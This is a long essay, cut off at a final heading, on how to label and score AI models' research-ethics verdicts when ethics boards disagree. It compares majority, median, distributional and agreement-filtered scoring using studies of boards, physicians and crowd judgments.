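Defenders of majority scoring can handle the 2-2-2 split by ordering the verdicts from approval through revision to rejection and taking the median. With two verdicts of each kind, both of the middle ones are "revise", so that becomes the label.

The philosopher Michael Morreau proved a jury theorem for the median. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem can hold even when judges are right less than half the time, provided that their chance of being right exceeds the difference between their chances of being too strict and too lenient. This condition is hardest to meet at the ends of the scale. When a study deserves rejection, a board can err only by being too lenient, so median labels may turn some deserved rejections into requests for revisions.

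A scale also allows partial credit. If the label is "reject", a model could lose less for answering "revise" than for answering "approve". But this helps the program that always answers "revise", because that answer is never more than one step from the label.

Alternatively, the tester could break ties by choosing the strictest of the tied verdicts, on the grounds that approving a dangerous study is worse than delaying a harmless one. The broad-consent case would then be labeled "reject". The tester could instead recruit a seventh board, whose verdict alone would decide the label. Either way, the tester should choose the tie rule before seeing the models' answers, because the choice could change which model scores highest.

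The tester has already counted the verdicts, so the easiest fix is to publish the margin beside the label, as in "revise, 9 of 15" for the herbal medicine trial and "revise, 15 of 20" for the infant sleep boxes. Readers could then check whether a model fails mainly on close cases or on ones where most boards agreed. But the margin also makes a strict pass or fail harder to defend, because readers can see that a model marked wrong for rejecting the herbal medicine trial agreed with six of the 15 boards. Plank goes further and recommends releasing every individual label and scoring models against the spread of labels as well as the single one.

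## Scoring against the whole distribution of verdicts

The second proposal follows from Plank's recommendation and uses the verdict distribution itself as the label. For the herbal medicine trial, that is 0% approve, 60% revise and 40% reject. The tester puts the case to the model many times and measures how closely the spread of its answers matches those percentages.

Supporters of this proposal regard a split as a fact about the case. An application sent back for revisions by nine of 15 boards differs from one sent back by all 15, but both get the majority label "revise". A model that always answers "revise" gets full marks on both, so scoring against the majority label rewards false certainty on the divided case. Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for such differences, avoiding "disagreement" because it implies that two views cannot both hold. Plank still counts some differences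 as errors, such as those caused by lapses of attention.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, go further and argue that when people legitimately disagree, the spread of their labels is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of a single right answer. They trained small classifiers on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and naming the object in an ambiguous picture. For each task, they trained one version on majority labels and another on the full spread. The version trained on the full spread picked the majority label about as often as the other on two tasks and more often on the sentence task (55.3% against 51.8%). It also came closer to the human spread on all three, but it was trained to do that, so this result is weak evidence that the spread was the right target.

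None of the three tasks involved moral judgment, where the word "legitimately" needs its own defence. Singh and colleagues also write that on a 60-40 split, a model that reports 60% confidence is more valuable than one that falsely claims certainty. For ethics boards, this conflates the share of boards that favour a verdict with the confidence a model should have that the verdict is better. A model may be right that 60% of boards would ask for revisions and still have good grounds to be 90% confident that revision is the better verdict.

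### Three kinds of pluralism

Matching a distribution is only one way for a model to reflect disagreement. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three:

- Overton pluralism, in which the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
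- Steerable pluralism, in which the model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user specifies.
- Distributional pluralism, in which the model gives each answer as often as a reference population does.

On the herbal medicine trial, an Overton-pluralistic model would explain the arguments for both revision and rejection in one response. A steerable model, prompted to answer as a board that puts scientific value first, would keep to that outlook throughout. A distributionally pluralistic model would answer "revise" in about 60 out of 100 runs and "reject" in the rest.

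Sorensen and colleagues suggest Overton pluralism for giving advice, steerable pluralism for products that users want to customise, and distributional pluralism for simulating a population, for example to try out survey questions. They warn that presenting every answer can create a false balance between strong and weak positions, and that steering a model towards a group can produce a stereotype of that group. A model that matches a population will repeat its common opinions most often, even the harmful ones. They add that randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control. Most advice on whether a study may go ahead seems to need that control.

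Distributional pluralism is the only kind of pluralism that a tester can score from verdict counts alone, and the tester must still specify which boards make up the population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys 70 works and shows how a pooled figure can mislead. Suppose that 80% of English boards and 20% of Australian boards would approve a study, and that the tester weights the two countries equally. A model that answers "approve" 20% of the time as an English board and 80% of the time as an Australian one matches the pooled rate of 50% exactly, but is wrong by 60 percentage points for each country.

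### Measuring the distance

Write p for the boards' share of each verdict and q for the model's share. Three common measures of the distance between them, each summed over the three verdicts, are:

Total variation = ½ Σ |p − q|

Squared distance = Σ (p − q)²

Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

Total variation runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the model's answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Squared distance runs from 0 to 2 and penalises one large gap more than several small ones. It is closely related to the Brier score, a standard way to grade weather forecasts and other probabilities. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two and, with logarithms to base 2, runs from 0 to 1. The related Kullback-Leibler divergence is simpler, but it can become infinite when one distribution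 gives a zero share to an answer that the other includes. No board approved the herbal medicine trial, so a single approval from the model could make the divergence infinite.

The table shows how four programs would score on the trial. None of them needs to read the application.

| Program's answers (approve / revise / reject) | Total variation | Squared distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
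| Always "revise" (0 / 100 / 0) | 0.40 | 0.320 | 0.24 |
| Always "reject" (0 / 0 / 100) | 0.60 | 0.720 | 0.40 |
| Uniform guess (33 / 33 / 33) | 0.33 | 0.187 | 0.20 |
| Coin toss between "revise" and "reject" (0 / 50 / 50) | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.01 |

Lower scores are better, so the uniform guess beats "always revise" on all three measures. On squared distance, "always revise" scores 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, and the uniform guess scores 0.333² + 0.267² + 0.067² = 0.187. Yet a third of the uniform guesses are approvals, which none of the 15 boards gave, while "always revise" agrees with nine of them. Although a majority label rewards a confident model whose output doesn't reflect the split, a distribution label can reward a program that divides its guesses evenly without using any information about the case.

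With three possible verdicts, the uniform guess has a smaller squared distance than "always revise" whenever fewer than two-thirds of boards ask for revisions. Across the five cases that more than three boards reviewed, "always revise" averages 0.236 and the uniform guess 0.276 (using Gale and colleagues' count for WHEAT's first stage). A better blind program would always answer 24% approve (counting conditional approvals), 71% revise and 5% reject, which are the outcomes Dixon-Woods and colleagues reported for full board meetings in 2015. It averages 0.142 on the same cases, and a model has to average less than that before its score is evidence that it used the application.

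A model can also score a small distance while never giving an answer that some boards gave. At WHEAT's first stage, always answering "revise" gives a total variation of only 0.08, even though one of the twelve boards chose "reject". Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting separately whether a model leaves out answers that a minority of people give.

### What 15 boards can tell a tester

The boards' percentages are estimates. When nine of 15 boards ask for revisions, the Wilson interval, a standard calculation, puts the true share between roughly 36% and 80%. A more cautious method gives 32% to 84%. For the infant sleep boxes, where 15 of 20 boards asked for revisions, the Wilson interval is 53% to 89%. The two Wilson intervals overlap too much to show which study divided boards more. Narrowing the range to five percentage points either side would require about 370 boards from a very large pool,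 or 57 of the 67 boards that England had in 2017.

This error affects the model's score as well. Suppose the true distribution for a case is 0/60/40 and a model's answers follow it perfectly. If the tester recruits n boards and runs the model k times, the average squared distance is still not zero:

Expected squared distance = (1 − Σ p²) × (1/n + 1/k)

With 15 boards and ten runs, this is 0.48 × (1/15 + 1/10), or 0.08. Running the model more times is easy and shrinks the second term, but only adding boards can shrink the first. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) found a similar error from sampling alone in opinion surveys, where 30 draws from the true distribution differed from it by an average total variation of 0.115. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) subtracts the error that a perfect sampler would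 make with the same number of draws. A tester using ethics boards could do the same.

Another response is to score only the order of the verdicts. *Threading the Needle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) supports this with evidence from 15 items that appear in four datasets, each labeled by different people. In pairwise comparisons of the datasets, the labels had identical shares only 2.2% of the time, but they came in the same order 43.3% of the time. The first figure exaggerates the instability, because one dataset had four annotators per item and another had 100, so their percentages would seldom be identical even if both groups thought alike. But the order still differed in more than half of the comparisons. For the herbal medicine trial, the order would be "revise", "reject", "approve". It would be the same if 95% of boards had asked for revisions and 5% had rejected the trial, so an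 order label discards most of what supporters of scoring the whole distribution want to keep.

### Physicians and models on clinical dilemmas

VALUEPRISM, the benchmark of 50 two-option clinical dilemmas, comes closest to testing the proposal on professional judgments. The 25 physicians on its panel all practised in the United States, and most came from academic medical centres. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two judges), was only 0.244.

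Chandak and colleagues tested 12 models in January 2026: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large, DeepSeek Chat, Qwen 3 Max, Kimi K2, Sonar Pro, GLM 4.6 and Ernie 4.5 VL. Several of their developers have since released stronger models. The ten runs on each case used a setting that allows responses to vary randomly. The researchers prompted each model to act as an experienced physician advising a patient and to recommend one of the two options.

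Chandak and colleagues compared the spread of answers using entropy, which for two options is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when the answers divide evenly. The physicians' median entropy was 0.855, which corresponds to a split of about 18 to 7. The median was 0 for 11 of the 12 models. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases.

The models were also no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians. The correlation between a model's entropy and the physicians' averaged −0.005 and ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. This is weaker evidence than the low entropy, because a correlation is hard to estimate when a model's answers almost never vary. Ten runs are also too few to reliably detect occasional variation. A model that would choose one option 95% of the time still has a 60% chance of choosing it in all ten runs. But a model that matched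 an 18-to-seven split would give the same answer in all ten runs less than 4% of the time, so the gap between models and physicians is much too large to be sampling noise.

The instruction to choose does not explain the gap. Chandak and colleagues removed that instruction and retested ten of the models, which could now decline to recommend either option. About 99% of responses still recommended one, and median entropy remained zero. In July 2026, they tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave near-unanimous answers in 46 of the 50 cases, compared with 40 for GPT-5.2.

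With two options, a coin toss has a smaller squared distance than any constant answer whenever the more popular option has less than 75% of the votes. On the 24 cases where neither option received more than 70% of the physicians' votes, a coin toss would therefore outscore a model that always sided with the majority, though the better score seems a poor reason to prefer a coin toss for medical advice.

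Chandak and colleagues also looked for the values behind the choices. Physicians and language models had helped to tag each recommendation according to whether it promoted, violated or did not affect each of the four principles of medical ethics. Holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily, for example, promotes doing good and avoiding harm but violates the patient's autonomy and fairness. The researchers then fitted this equation to each decision-maker's answers:

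log-odds of choosing option 1 = Σ w × Δ, summed over the four principles

Δ is the difference between the two options' tags for a principle, where a tag is +1 if the option promotes the principle, 0 if it has no effect and −1 if it violates it. The weight that best explains the choices is w. They converted the four weights into shares that add up to 100% and called these a value profile.

Eight of the 12 models had profiles within the range around the physicians' pooled profile that contained 95% of individual physicians. GPT-5.6 Sol was just inside this range. The four models outside it, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8% of the total weight, compared with 43.7% in the physicians' pooled profile.

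This test is easy to pass because noisy individual profiles widen the range a model has to fall inside. Each physician's profile rests on 50 single answers, and for 14 of the 25 physicians, the method could not distinguish the weights from equal ones. The profiles also depend on the tags. When eight physicians tagged the cases again, only two of the 12 models kept the same ranking of all four principles, although the models closest to the physicians mostly remained the closest.

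A model can have a typical physician's priorities and still reproduce none of the splits among physicians. The 25 physicians answered each case once, so the spread in their answers comes entirely from differences between people. One physician who answered the same case ten times might have been as consistent as the models, but the study did not test this. It found that one model resembles one opinionated physician more than it resembles a panel.

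A panel of models might come closer than a single model to the diversity among physicians. Chandak and colleagues found that the value profiles of the 12 models did not differ significantly in diversity from those of the physicians. The models' explanations were broader than their recommendations. On average, they mentioned 86% of the principles at stake in a case, weighting the two sides equally. This is a form of Overton pluralism without distributional pluralism, as Sorensen and colleagues define those terms. A test that recorded only the spread of recommendations would miss the breadth of the explanations.

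### Everyday dilemmas and an online crowd

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test with ordinary people as the reference population. The researchers collected posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each post to remove the forum's distinctive style. The researchers discarded every post that the model still recognised as coming from the forum, because models are trained heavily on Reddit and might have memorised the original verdicts. This left 1,618 dilemmas, about 7% of the original collection, with 51,776 human judgments of "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

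The ten models were GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini from OpenAI; Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic; and DBRX Instruct, Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large and Qwen 1.5 72B. All are now several generations old. Each model judged each dilemma as many times as people had, an average of 32. The researchers measured the gap between the model's share of "acceptable" answers and the human share. With two possible answers, this gap equals the total variation distance.

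The OpenAI models had the smallest average gaps, at 0.23 to 0.25. A council that drew its answers from all ten models did slightly better, at 0.22. The models came close to the human shares where at least 90% of people agreed. Where people were split almost evenly, the gap grew to about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.3 for the council, because the models often kept returning one answer, usually "acceptable". A coin toss would have produced a gap of about 0.1 on those dilemmas.

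The council's modest gain suggests that combining several models may not imitate a panel of boards well. If most models tend to give the same answer, adding more of them does little to restore the minority's view.

Russo and colleagues then tried to widen the spread. They extracted the values that people had mentioned in their explanations, such as honesty or compassion, and sorted them into 60 groups. Ten of these groups accounted for 81.6% of the values the models mentioned but only 35.2% of those people mentioned. The researchers' method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, works as follows:

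1. Estimate how often people mention each value in dilemmas on a given topic, such as family or work.
2. Before each run, draw a few values at random in those proportions, with a weight for each.
3. Put the values into the prompt and ask the model to judge the dilemma by them.

The average gap fell from the council's 22 percentage points to eight, which the researchers report as a 64.3% improvement. On the most divided dilemmas, it fell from 31 points to five.

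The gain may be smaller on new material, because the value frequencies came from people's explanations of the same dilemmas that the researchers used for testing. The variety in the answers also comes from the random draw of values given to the model, which may respond quite predictably to each set. This works well for a simulation, but it gives little reason to credit the model with understanding moral disagreement.

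A tester would need ethics boards' reasons as well as their verdicts to use the method with them. The published comments on WHEAT could provide some of those reasons. The Reddit results apply less well to boards, because forum users judge after the event whether somebody behaved badly, alone and with nothing at stake, while a board decides in advance whether a study may expose people to risk.

### Acting out a split or forecasting it

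The main objection to distribution scoring is that an adviser should not decide at random. Six of 15 boards rejected the herbal medicine trial, but that doesn't mean a single adviser should reject it 40% of the time. Researchers who submitted the same application twice could then get opposite answers for no reason. Each board that rejected the trial discussed it first and recorded its concerns in its minutes. A model can match the boards' rejection rate without judging the application the way any of them did.

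Random answers also lower agreement. If boards split 60/40 between "revise" and "reject", a model that always answers "revise" agrees with a randomly chosen board 60% of the time. A model that answers "revise" 60% of the time and "reject" 40% of the time agrees with a randomly chosen board only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The second model gets a perfect distribution score but predicts the next board's verdict less accurately.

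Supporters can reply that a random model would be no less fair than the current system, where the decision can already depend on which board reviews the application. They can also argue that if every hospital consulted the same consistent model, an option that 40% of experts prefer might never be recommended. Chandak and colleagues raise this concern about medical advice, since patients can now get a second opinion from a physician with different priorities.

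The concern is serious, but giving random advice addresses it poorly. A patient who receives either the majority or the minority recommendation learns nothing about the other view. A model can instead give one recommendation and include how experts divide: "Ask for revisions, though about four boards in ten would probably reject this." Every user then sees the minority view, and nobody's outcome depends on chance. Wu and Bodhwani make the same distinction between learning what people believe and deciding how a system should act on those beliefs.

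A tester can therefore measure how well a model reproduces the distribution of verdicts in its answers over many runs, and how well it forecasts the percentages in a single answer. Models are usually better at forecasting.

Meister and colleagues tested three ways of getting a model's estimate of how people answer survey questions about politics, cultural values and books. They used GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B. When the models stated percentages, their average total variation from the human answers was between 0.23 and 0.29. When they wrote out 30 simulated answers, it was between 0.28 and 0.33. For three of the models, the researchers also measured the probabilities assigned internally to each answer option. Without adjustment, these were between 0.46 and 0.55 away from the human answers, worse than a uniform guess at 0.36. A tester who relied on the internal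 probabilities would have underestimated what the models knew about public opinion.

The gap persists in much newer models. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, compared models with thousands of people on personality surveys and economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger. They measured how far the predicted choices would have to move, on average, to match the human ones. On single-round games, with choices on a scale from 0 to 100, the results for three recent models were:

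| Model | Repeated simulated choices | Stated distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 |

Across the benchmark, most of the general-purpose models described people better than they simulated them, while models trained specially on behavioural data tended to do the opposite.

The difficulty can arise even when the prompt gives the correct percentages. Arabi and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to toss a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. It gave heads a probability of 67.8%. They then trained it by rewarding outcomes it produced too rarely and penalizing those it produced too often, which lowered the probability to 4.1%. Larger models without this training were no better than the small one at sampling from unfamiliar distributions. A poor match over repeated runs may therefore reflect a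 general weakness at producing random answers rather than anything to do with ethics. A few hours of training can reduce that weakness.

VALUEPRISM and *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* both measured models' answers over repeated runs. The main prompt in one study asked for an experienced physician's recommendation, and the main prompt in the other asked for an impartial moral evaluation. Neither prompt asked for a varied set of answers, and neither study asked a model what share of physicians or forum users would choose each option. The results show that the models did not reproduce human disagreement when asked for their own judgment, but not whether they could have predicted it.

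A tester could ask a model, "Of 100 ethics boards reviewing this application, how many would approve it, ask for revisions or reject it?" The tester could then grade the answer with the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the forecast and one board's verdict, with that verdict counted as 100% and the others as 0%. On the herbal medicine trial, a forecast that matches the true shares (0% approve, 60% revise, 40% reject) scores 0.32 against each board that asked for revisions and 0.72 against each that rejected, for an average of 0.48. A forecast of 100% "revise" averages 0.80, and an even split across the three verdicts averages 0.67. No forecast has a lower average than the true shares, so a model does best by stating them.

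Because the rule works on one verdict at a time, a tester could score forecasts on ordinary archives, where each application went to a single board. Across a thousand applications, a model that correctly predicted which ones divide boards would score better on average than one that did not. The tester would still need access to confidential paperwork, and could not tell from one verdict how boards would have split on that application.

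AI models may be able to forecast the distribution of verdicts well. Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to estimate how various groups had answered two of their three sets of survey questions. The workers' average error was 0.25, compared with 0.20 for GPT-4. Ethics boards may not be hard to match either, since the Australian boards' confidence that other boards would agree with them was unreliable.

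But a forecast tests knowledge of boards, which a model could have without good moral judgment. It might learn that boards dislike opt-out consent and predict rejections accurately, while being unable to judge whether the dislike is justified. A tester who wants to evaluate the model as an adviser also has to ask for its own verdict and score that separately, against a standard other than the spread of the boards' verdicts.

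## Scoring only the cases where boards converge

The third proposal is to score a model only on cases where the boards converge. With a threshold of 80% agreement, for example, the test would exclude the herbal medicine trial, which split the boards nine to six.

The best argument for scoring only these cases is that a wrong answer is hard to excuse. If a dozen boards independently sent back a study and a model approves it, none of those boards' decisions supports the model's answer. The tester also doesn't have to take a side in disputes that experts haven't settled.

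Condorcet's assumptions point the same way. If each board is right with probability p, and two possible verdicts are equally likely beforehand to be correct, then:

Odds that the majority is right = (p / (1 − p))^m

Here m is the margin, the number of boards in the majority minus the number in the minority. If p is 60%, a nine-to-six split gives odds of about 3.4 to 1, while twelve unanimous boards give odds of about 130 to 1.

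### How ETHICS and MoralChoice chose their cases

Filtering by agreement has a history in tests of everyday morality. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, introduced the ETHICS benchmark, which has more than 130,000 examples. They wanted clear-cut cases, so they avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and discarded examples on which people disagreed. The judges were online crowd workers and Reddit voters, not the students whom Sam and Vavekanand mention. The rule for keeping an example varied:

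| Part of ETHICS | Judges | Rule for keeping an example |
|---|---|---|
| Justice, duties, short commonsense stories | 5 workers | At least 4 agree |
| Virtues | 3 workers | All 3 agree |
| Well-being | 7 workers, ranking scenarios by pleasantness | A majority agrees with every comparison |
| Long commonsense stories from Reddit | At least 100 votes | At least 95% of votes for one verdict |

"Agreement" in the ETHICS benchmark can therefore mean four out of seven workers or 95 out of 100 voters. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) objects that ETHICS documents its design choices mainly in appendices, where readers easily overlook them. The rules for crowd workers are in those appendices.

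Agreement also depends on whom the researchers ask. The original workers came from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. When workers in India relabeled the short commonsense test examples, their majority vote matched 93.9% of the original labels. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms rather than different values.

The examples are clear only under ordinary assumptions. ETHICS treats "I broke into a building" as wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. This simplification is sensible for one-sentence stories, but much of an ethics board's work is looking for unusual circumstances.

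*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) keeps ambiguous cases in a separate set. Its survey, MoralChoice, has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether a driver should slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. GPT-4 wrote 1,142 candidate scenarios, the researchers removed duplicates, and three annotators then voted on whether one action was clearly preferable.

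The 680 high-ambiguity scenarios each offer two potentially bad options, such as helping a terminally ill mother die at her request or refusing. The researchers wrote 100 of these, used an older OpenAI model to produce 2,000 more, and removed duplicates and incoherent examples themselves. The label "high-ambiguity" reflects their intent, because they did not ask a panel whether people disagreed about the remaining scenarios.

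Researchers still use both datasets. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, 2024) calls ETHICS probably the most-cited dataset for testing the ethical capabilities of language models. *JETHICS* (2025) is a Japanese counterpart that also excludes examples on which evaluators disagreed. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses the short commonsense stories to check whether compressing a model damages its moral judgment.

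Those short stories no longer separate good models from one another. In *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), the best prompts brought GPT-4.1 to 96%, a Claude model to 94% and a Gemini model to 93%. Scores are lower on other parts of ETHICS. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports only 67.4% for GPT-5 on 400 examples from the benchmark. On the virtue examples, all three models tested scored below the 88.3% that a program could get by giving the same answer every time. Filtering for agreement does not prevent one label from dominating, which is also the problem with "revise".

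Some researchers now use only the ambiguous half of MoralChoice. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) did so because people's judgments on the other half are usually clear and uncontroversial. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses all 1,367 scenarios, but it measures how often two AI agents choose the same action, which requires no answer key.

### Panel size and threshold

Whether a case counts as convergent depends on how many boards reviewed it. If each board has an 80% chance of giving a particular verdict, three boards will all give it about 51% of the time (0.8³), but twelve will do so only about 7% of the time (0.8¹²). The table shows how often a panel would pass each of four rules, depending on the share of all boards that favour the verdict.

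| Rule | 60% favour it | 80% favour it | 95% favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 22% | 51% | 86% |
| 4 of 5 | 34% | 74% | 98% |
| 10 of 12 | 8% | 56% | 98% |
| 12 of 12 | 0.2% | 7% | 54% |

Requiring twelve boards to be unanimous would exclude almost half of the cases on which 95% of boards agree. The four-of-five rule from ETHICS would admit about a third of the cases on which boards split 60/40. A tester who combines records from panels of different sizes and requires every panel to be unanimous will mostly select cases that few boards reviewed.

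In the English records, Angell and colleagues' three boards were unanimous on 11 of 18 applications. At least nine of those 11 verdicts were requests for revisions, because one of the boards gave only two verdicts of any other kind. If each board had assigned its verdicts at random but asked for revisions as often as it really did (16, 14 and 12 times), all three would still have asked for revisions on about eight applications. Much of the agreement could therefore be due to how often the boards ask for revisions.

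None of the five cases with larger panels produced a unanimous verdict at first review. This is what different thresholds would keep:

| Threshold | Cases that pass | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | n/a |
| 90% | WHEAT, by Gale and colleagues' count only | Revise |
| 80% | WHEAT and the Australian request without broad consent | Revise |
| 75% | The same two and the infant sleep boxes | Revise |
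| 60% | The same three and the herbal medicine trial | Revise |

Every label is "revise", so even with the filter, a program that always gives that answer gets every case right. There are also too few boards to apply the 80% threshold reliably. Ten of 12 boards asked for revisions to the Australian request, but the Wilson interval for the true share runs from 55% to 95%.

A percentage threshold can discard the stronger evidence. The infant sleep boxes split the boards 15 to 5, a margin of ten, and the Australian request split them 10 to 2, a margin of eight. By the formula above, with p at 60%, the odds that the majority is right are about 58 to 1 for the sleep boxes and 26 to 1 for the Australian request. Yet an 80% threshold drops the sleep boxes and keeps the Australian request. A minimum margin is therefore better for someone who filters cases because agreement is evidence of accuracy,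 while a percentage is better for someone who only wants cases that few boards would dispute.

WHEAT also changes category between stages. At first review it passes an 80% threshold by either Trace and Kolstoe's count or Gale and colleagues', but it fails on the final verdicts, where the majority was 75%. A benchmark built on first responses would classify the trial as settled, even though its boards later divided over opt-out consent.

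### What agreement can hide

An agreement filter tends to keep easy cases and drop the ones on which people most want advice. A checklist can show a researcher that a consent form lacks a contact number. A second opinion would be worth having on a harder question, such as whether a trial on premature babies may use opt-out consent. Plank objects that filtering wastes data, and cites evidence that models trained only on high-agreement examples can perform worse. That evidence concerns training, but a test made only of such examples also leaves out the cases on which boards disagree.

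Boards may also agree because they apply the same rule. UK boards must not approve research they believe to be illegal, so they would probably all reject a plainly unlawful study, and a model could match that decision through legal knowledge alone. Sam and Vavekanand, whose benchmarks rely on such rules, acknowledge that what is legal may not always be ethical.

An oversight that most boards share is harder to detect. The Australian boards that saw no broad consent had to consider waiving consent, and national guidelines list nine criteria for a waiver. Warren and colleagues found that only three of the nine came up in the records of at least half the boards, and suggest that some boards may have missed important points. The count probably makes the boards look worse than they were. It covers all 18 boards, but only 12 had the version that needed a waiver, so a criterion that only those boards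 raised had to appear in nine of their 12 records to reach half. Boards may also have discussed criteria without recording them. Still, if most boards did skip some criteria, a model that checked all nine and reached a different verdict would lose marks even though it had been more thorough.

Finally, a model can pass while mishandling every contested case. At the 80% threshold, it only has to answer "revise" to WHEAT and to one version of the Australian request. It would lose no points for approving both the herbal medicine trial and the infant sleep boxes, which none of 35 boards did.

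### Agreement as a minimum standard

Supporters can accept these objections and treat the convergent set as a minimum standard. A model that fails it is unfit to advise on research ethics, and one that passes goes on to harder tests. This is the most defensible use of the filter, because it doesn't require supporters to claim anything about how the model handles disputes.

Scoring only the cases where boards converge requires many more cases than the records contain. If a model passes n cases without a mistake, its true failure rate on such cases could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. This upper limit is 78% for two cases and 3% for 100.

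A minimum standard can also use cases where boards agree only on which verdict is unacceptable. No board approved the herbal medicine trial, the sleep boxes or the Australian request that lacked broad consent. A tester could fail any model that approves one of these studies and accept either of the other verdicts. This recovers two cases that the 80% threshold removes. But it catches only models that are too permissive, so the program that always answers "revise" would still pass.

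Narrower questions would help catch a program that finds fault with everything. All 12 WHEAT boards accepted the researchers' plan to take trial data from electronic patient records, even though they never agreed on the trial as a whole. A tester could ask about that plan alone and use "acceptable" as the label, and such a program would fail. The label assumes, however, that boards which raised no concern about the records had considered them.

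### Testing whether a model recognises a contested case

The discarded cases can be used to test whether a model recognises that they are contested. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this with about 1,000 Reddit stories on which between 40% and 60% of votes favoured one verdict. They checked whether models were less certain about these stories than about clear-cut ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen contested story receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen clear-cut one, so guessing gives 50%. Three early language models scored 56%, 58% and 69%. ALBERT-xxlarge had the lowest score, although it had the highest average of the three on the main benchmark. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a model that did well on clear-cut cases was evidently not always good at spotting contested ones.

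Their design leaves out every Reddit story with between 60% and 95% agreement. This makes both labels more reliable, but most of the ethics boards' cases fall in that range. None of the five larger ones would count as clear, and only the herbal medicine trial, at exactly 60%, would clearly count as contested.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, used three categories instead of two. They surveyed 132 people on 20 scenarios based on MoralChoice's ambiguous set. If more than 60% of people chose to break a moral rule, the label was "rule-violating"; below 40% it was "rule-adhering", and anything between was "ambiguous". They sorted each model's answers over 60 runs the same way. GPT-4o mini matched the human category on 65% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50%. Because this method measures ambiguity only by how much a model's choices vary,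 a model that always recommends the same action gets no credit for correctly explaining that people disagree about it.

Counting how often a model describes a case as contested is more direct. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, did this with a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B. The model recognised ambiguity in 16.0% of the high-ambiguity scenarios and called only five of 587 low-ambiguity ones (the original set has 687) irresolvable. After training that rewarded good arguments, the figures were 19.1% and three. Adding four worked examples to the original model's prompt raised the number of false alarms from five to 32. A tester needs both figures, because a model can detect more contested cases simply by calling more cases contested.

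For ethics boards, the tester could add "reasonable boards differ" to the three verdicts and count it as correct on contested cases and wrong on convergent ones. A program could game this by giving that answer every time. With an 80% threshold, three of the five larger cases are contested, so that program would score 60%, and one that always answered "revise" would score 40%. Scoring contested and convergent cases separately and averaging the two scores would give both programs 50%.

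Abstention needs its own scoring rule because "I don't know" is a different answer from "reasonable boards differ". A model may be confident that boards would divide, or unsure about a case on which they all agree. Suppose a correct verdict earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong verdict loses w points. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds w / (1 + w). That threshold is 80% if the penalty is four points, and if there is no penalty, the model should always guess. A very large penalty makes it safest to abstain on everything, so the tester should also report how many convergent cases the model answered.

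A model could also give a verdict every time and add that some boards might disagree. The tester can check that caveat by asking the model to forecast what share of boards would give the most common verdict, and counting any forecast below 80% as a claim that the case is contested.

A program could also cheat by using surface clues. GPT-4 wrote MoralChoice's low-ambiguity scenarios and a different model wrote most of the high-ambiguity ones, so a program might tell the two sets apart by their style. Pairs of cases that differ in one morally important detail, such as the two versions of the Australian application, would make this much harder. A model that recognises contested cases should flag only the version with broad consent as contested, although six boards are too few to be sure that label is right.

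## Scoring the reasons instead of the verdict

Five of the 20 boards that reviewed the infant sleep boxes rejected the study. Trace and Kolstoe report that these boards cited either the safety of the boxes or the recruitment of vulnerable mothers. A benchmark of verdicts would record "reject" for all five, and a model could match that label for a reason none of them gave. The fourth proposal therefore uses the boards' reasons as the label and scores a model on the concerns it raises.

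The American boards in Goldman and Katz's 1982 experiment also gave inconsistent reasons for withholding approval. Boards can share a concern and still reach different verdicts. All 12 WHEAT boards discussed opt-out consent, and eight commented on whether it was ethical in principle, but only three rejected the trial in the end.

### Compliance and ethics

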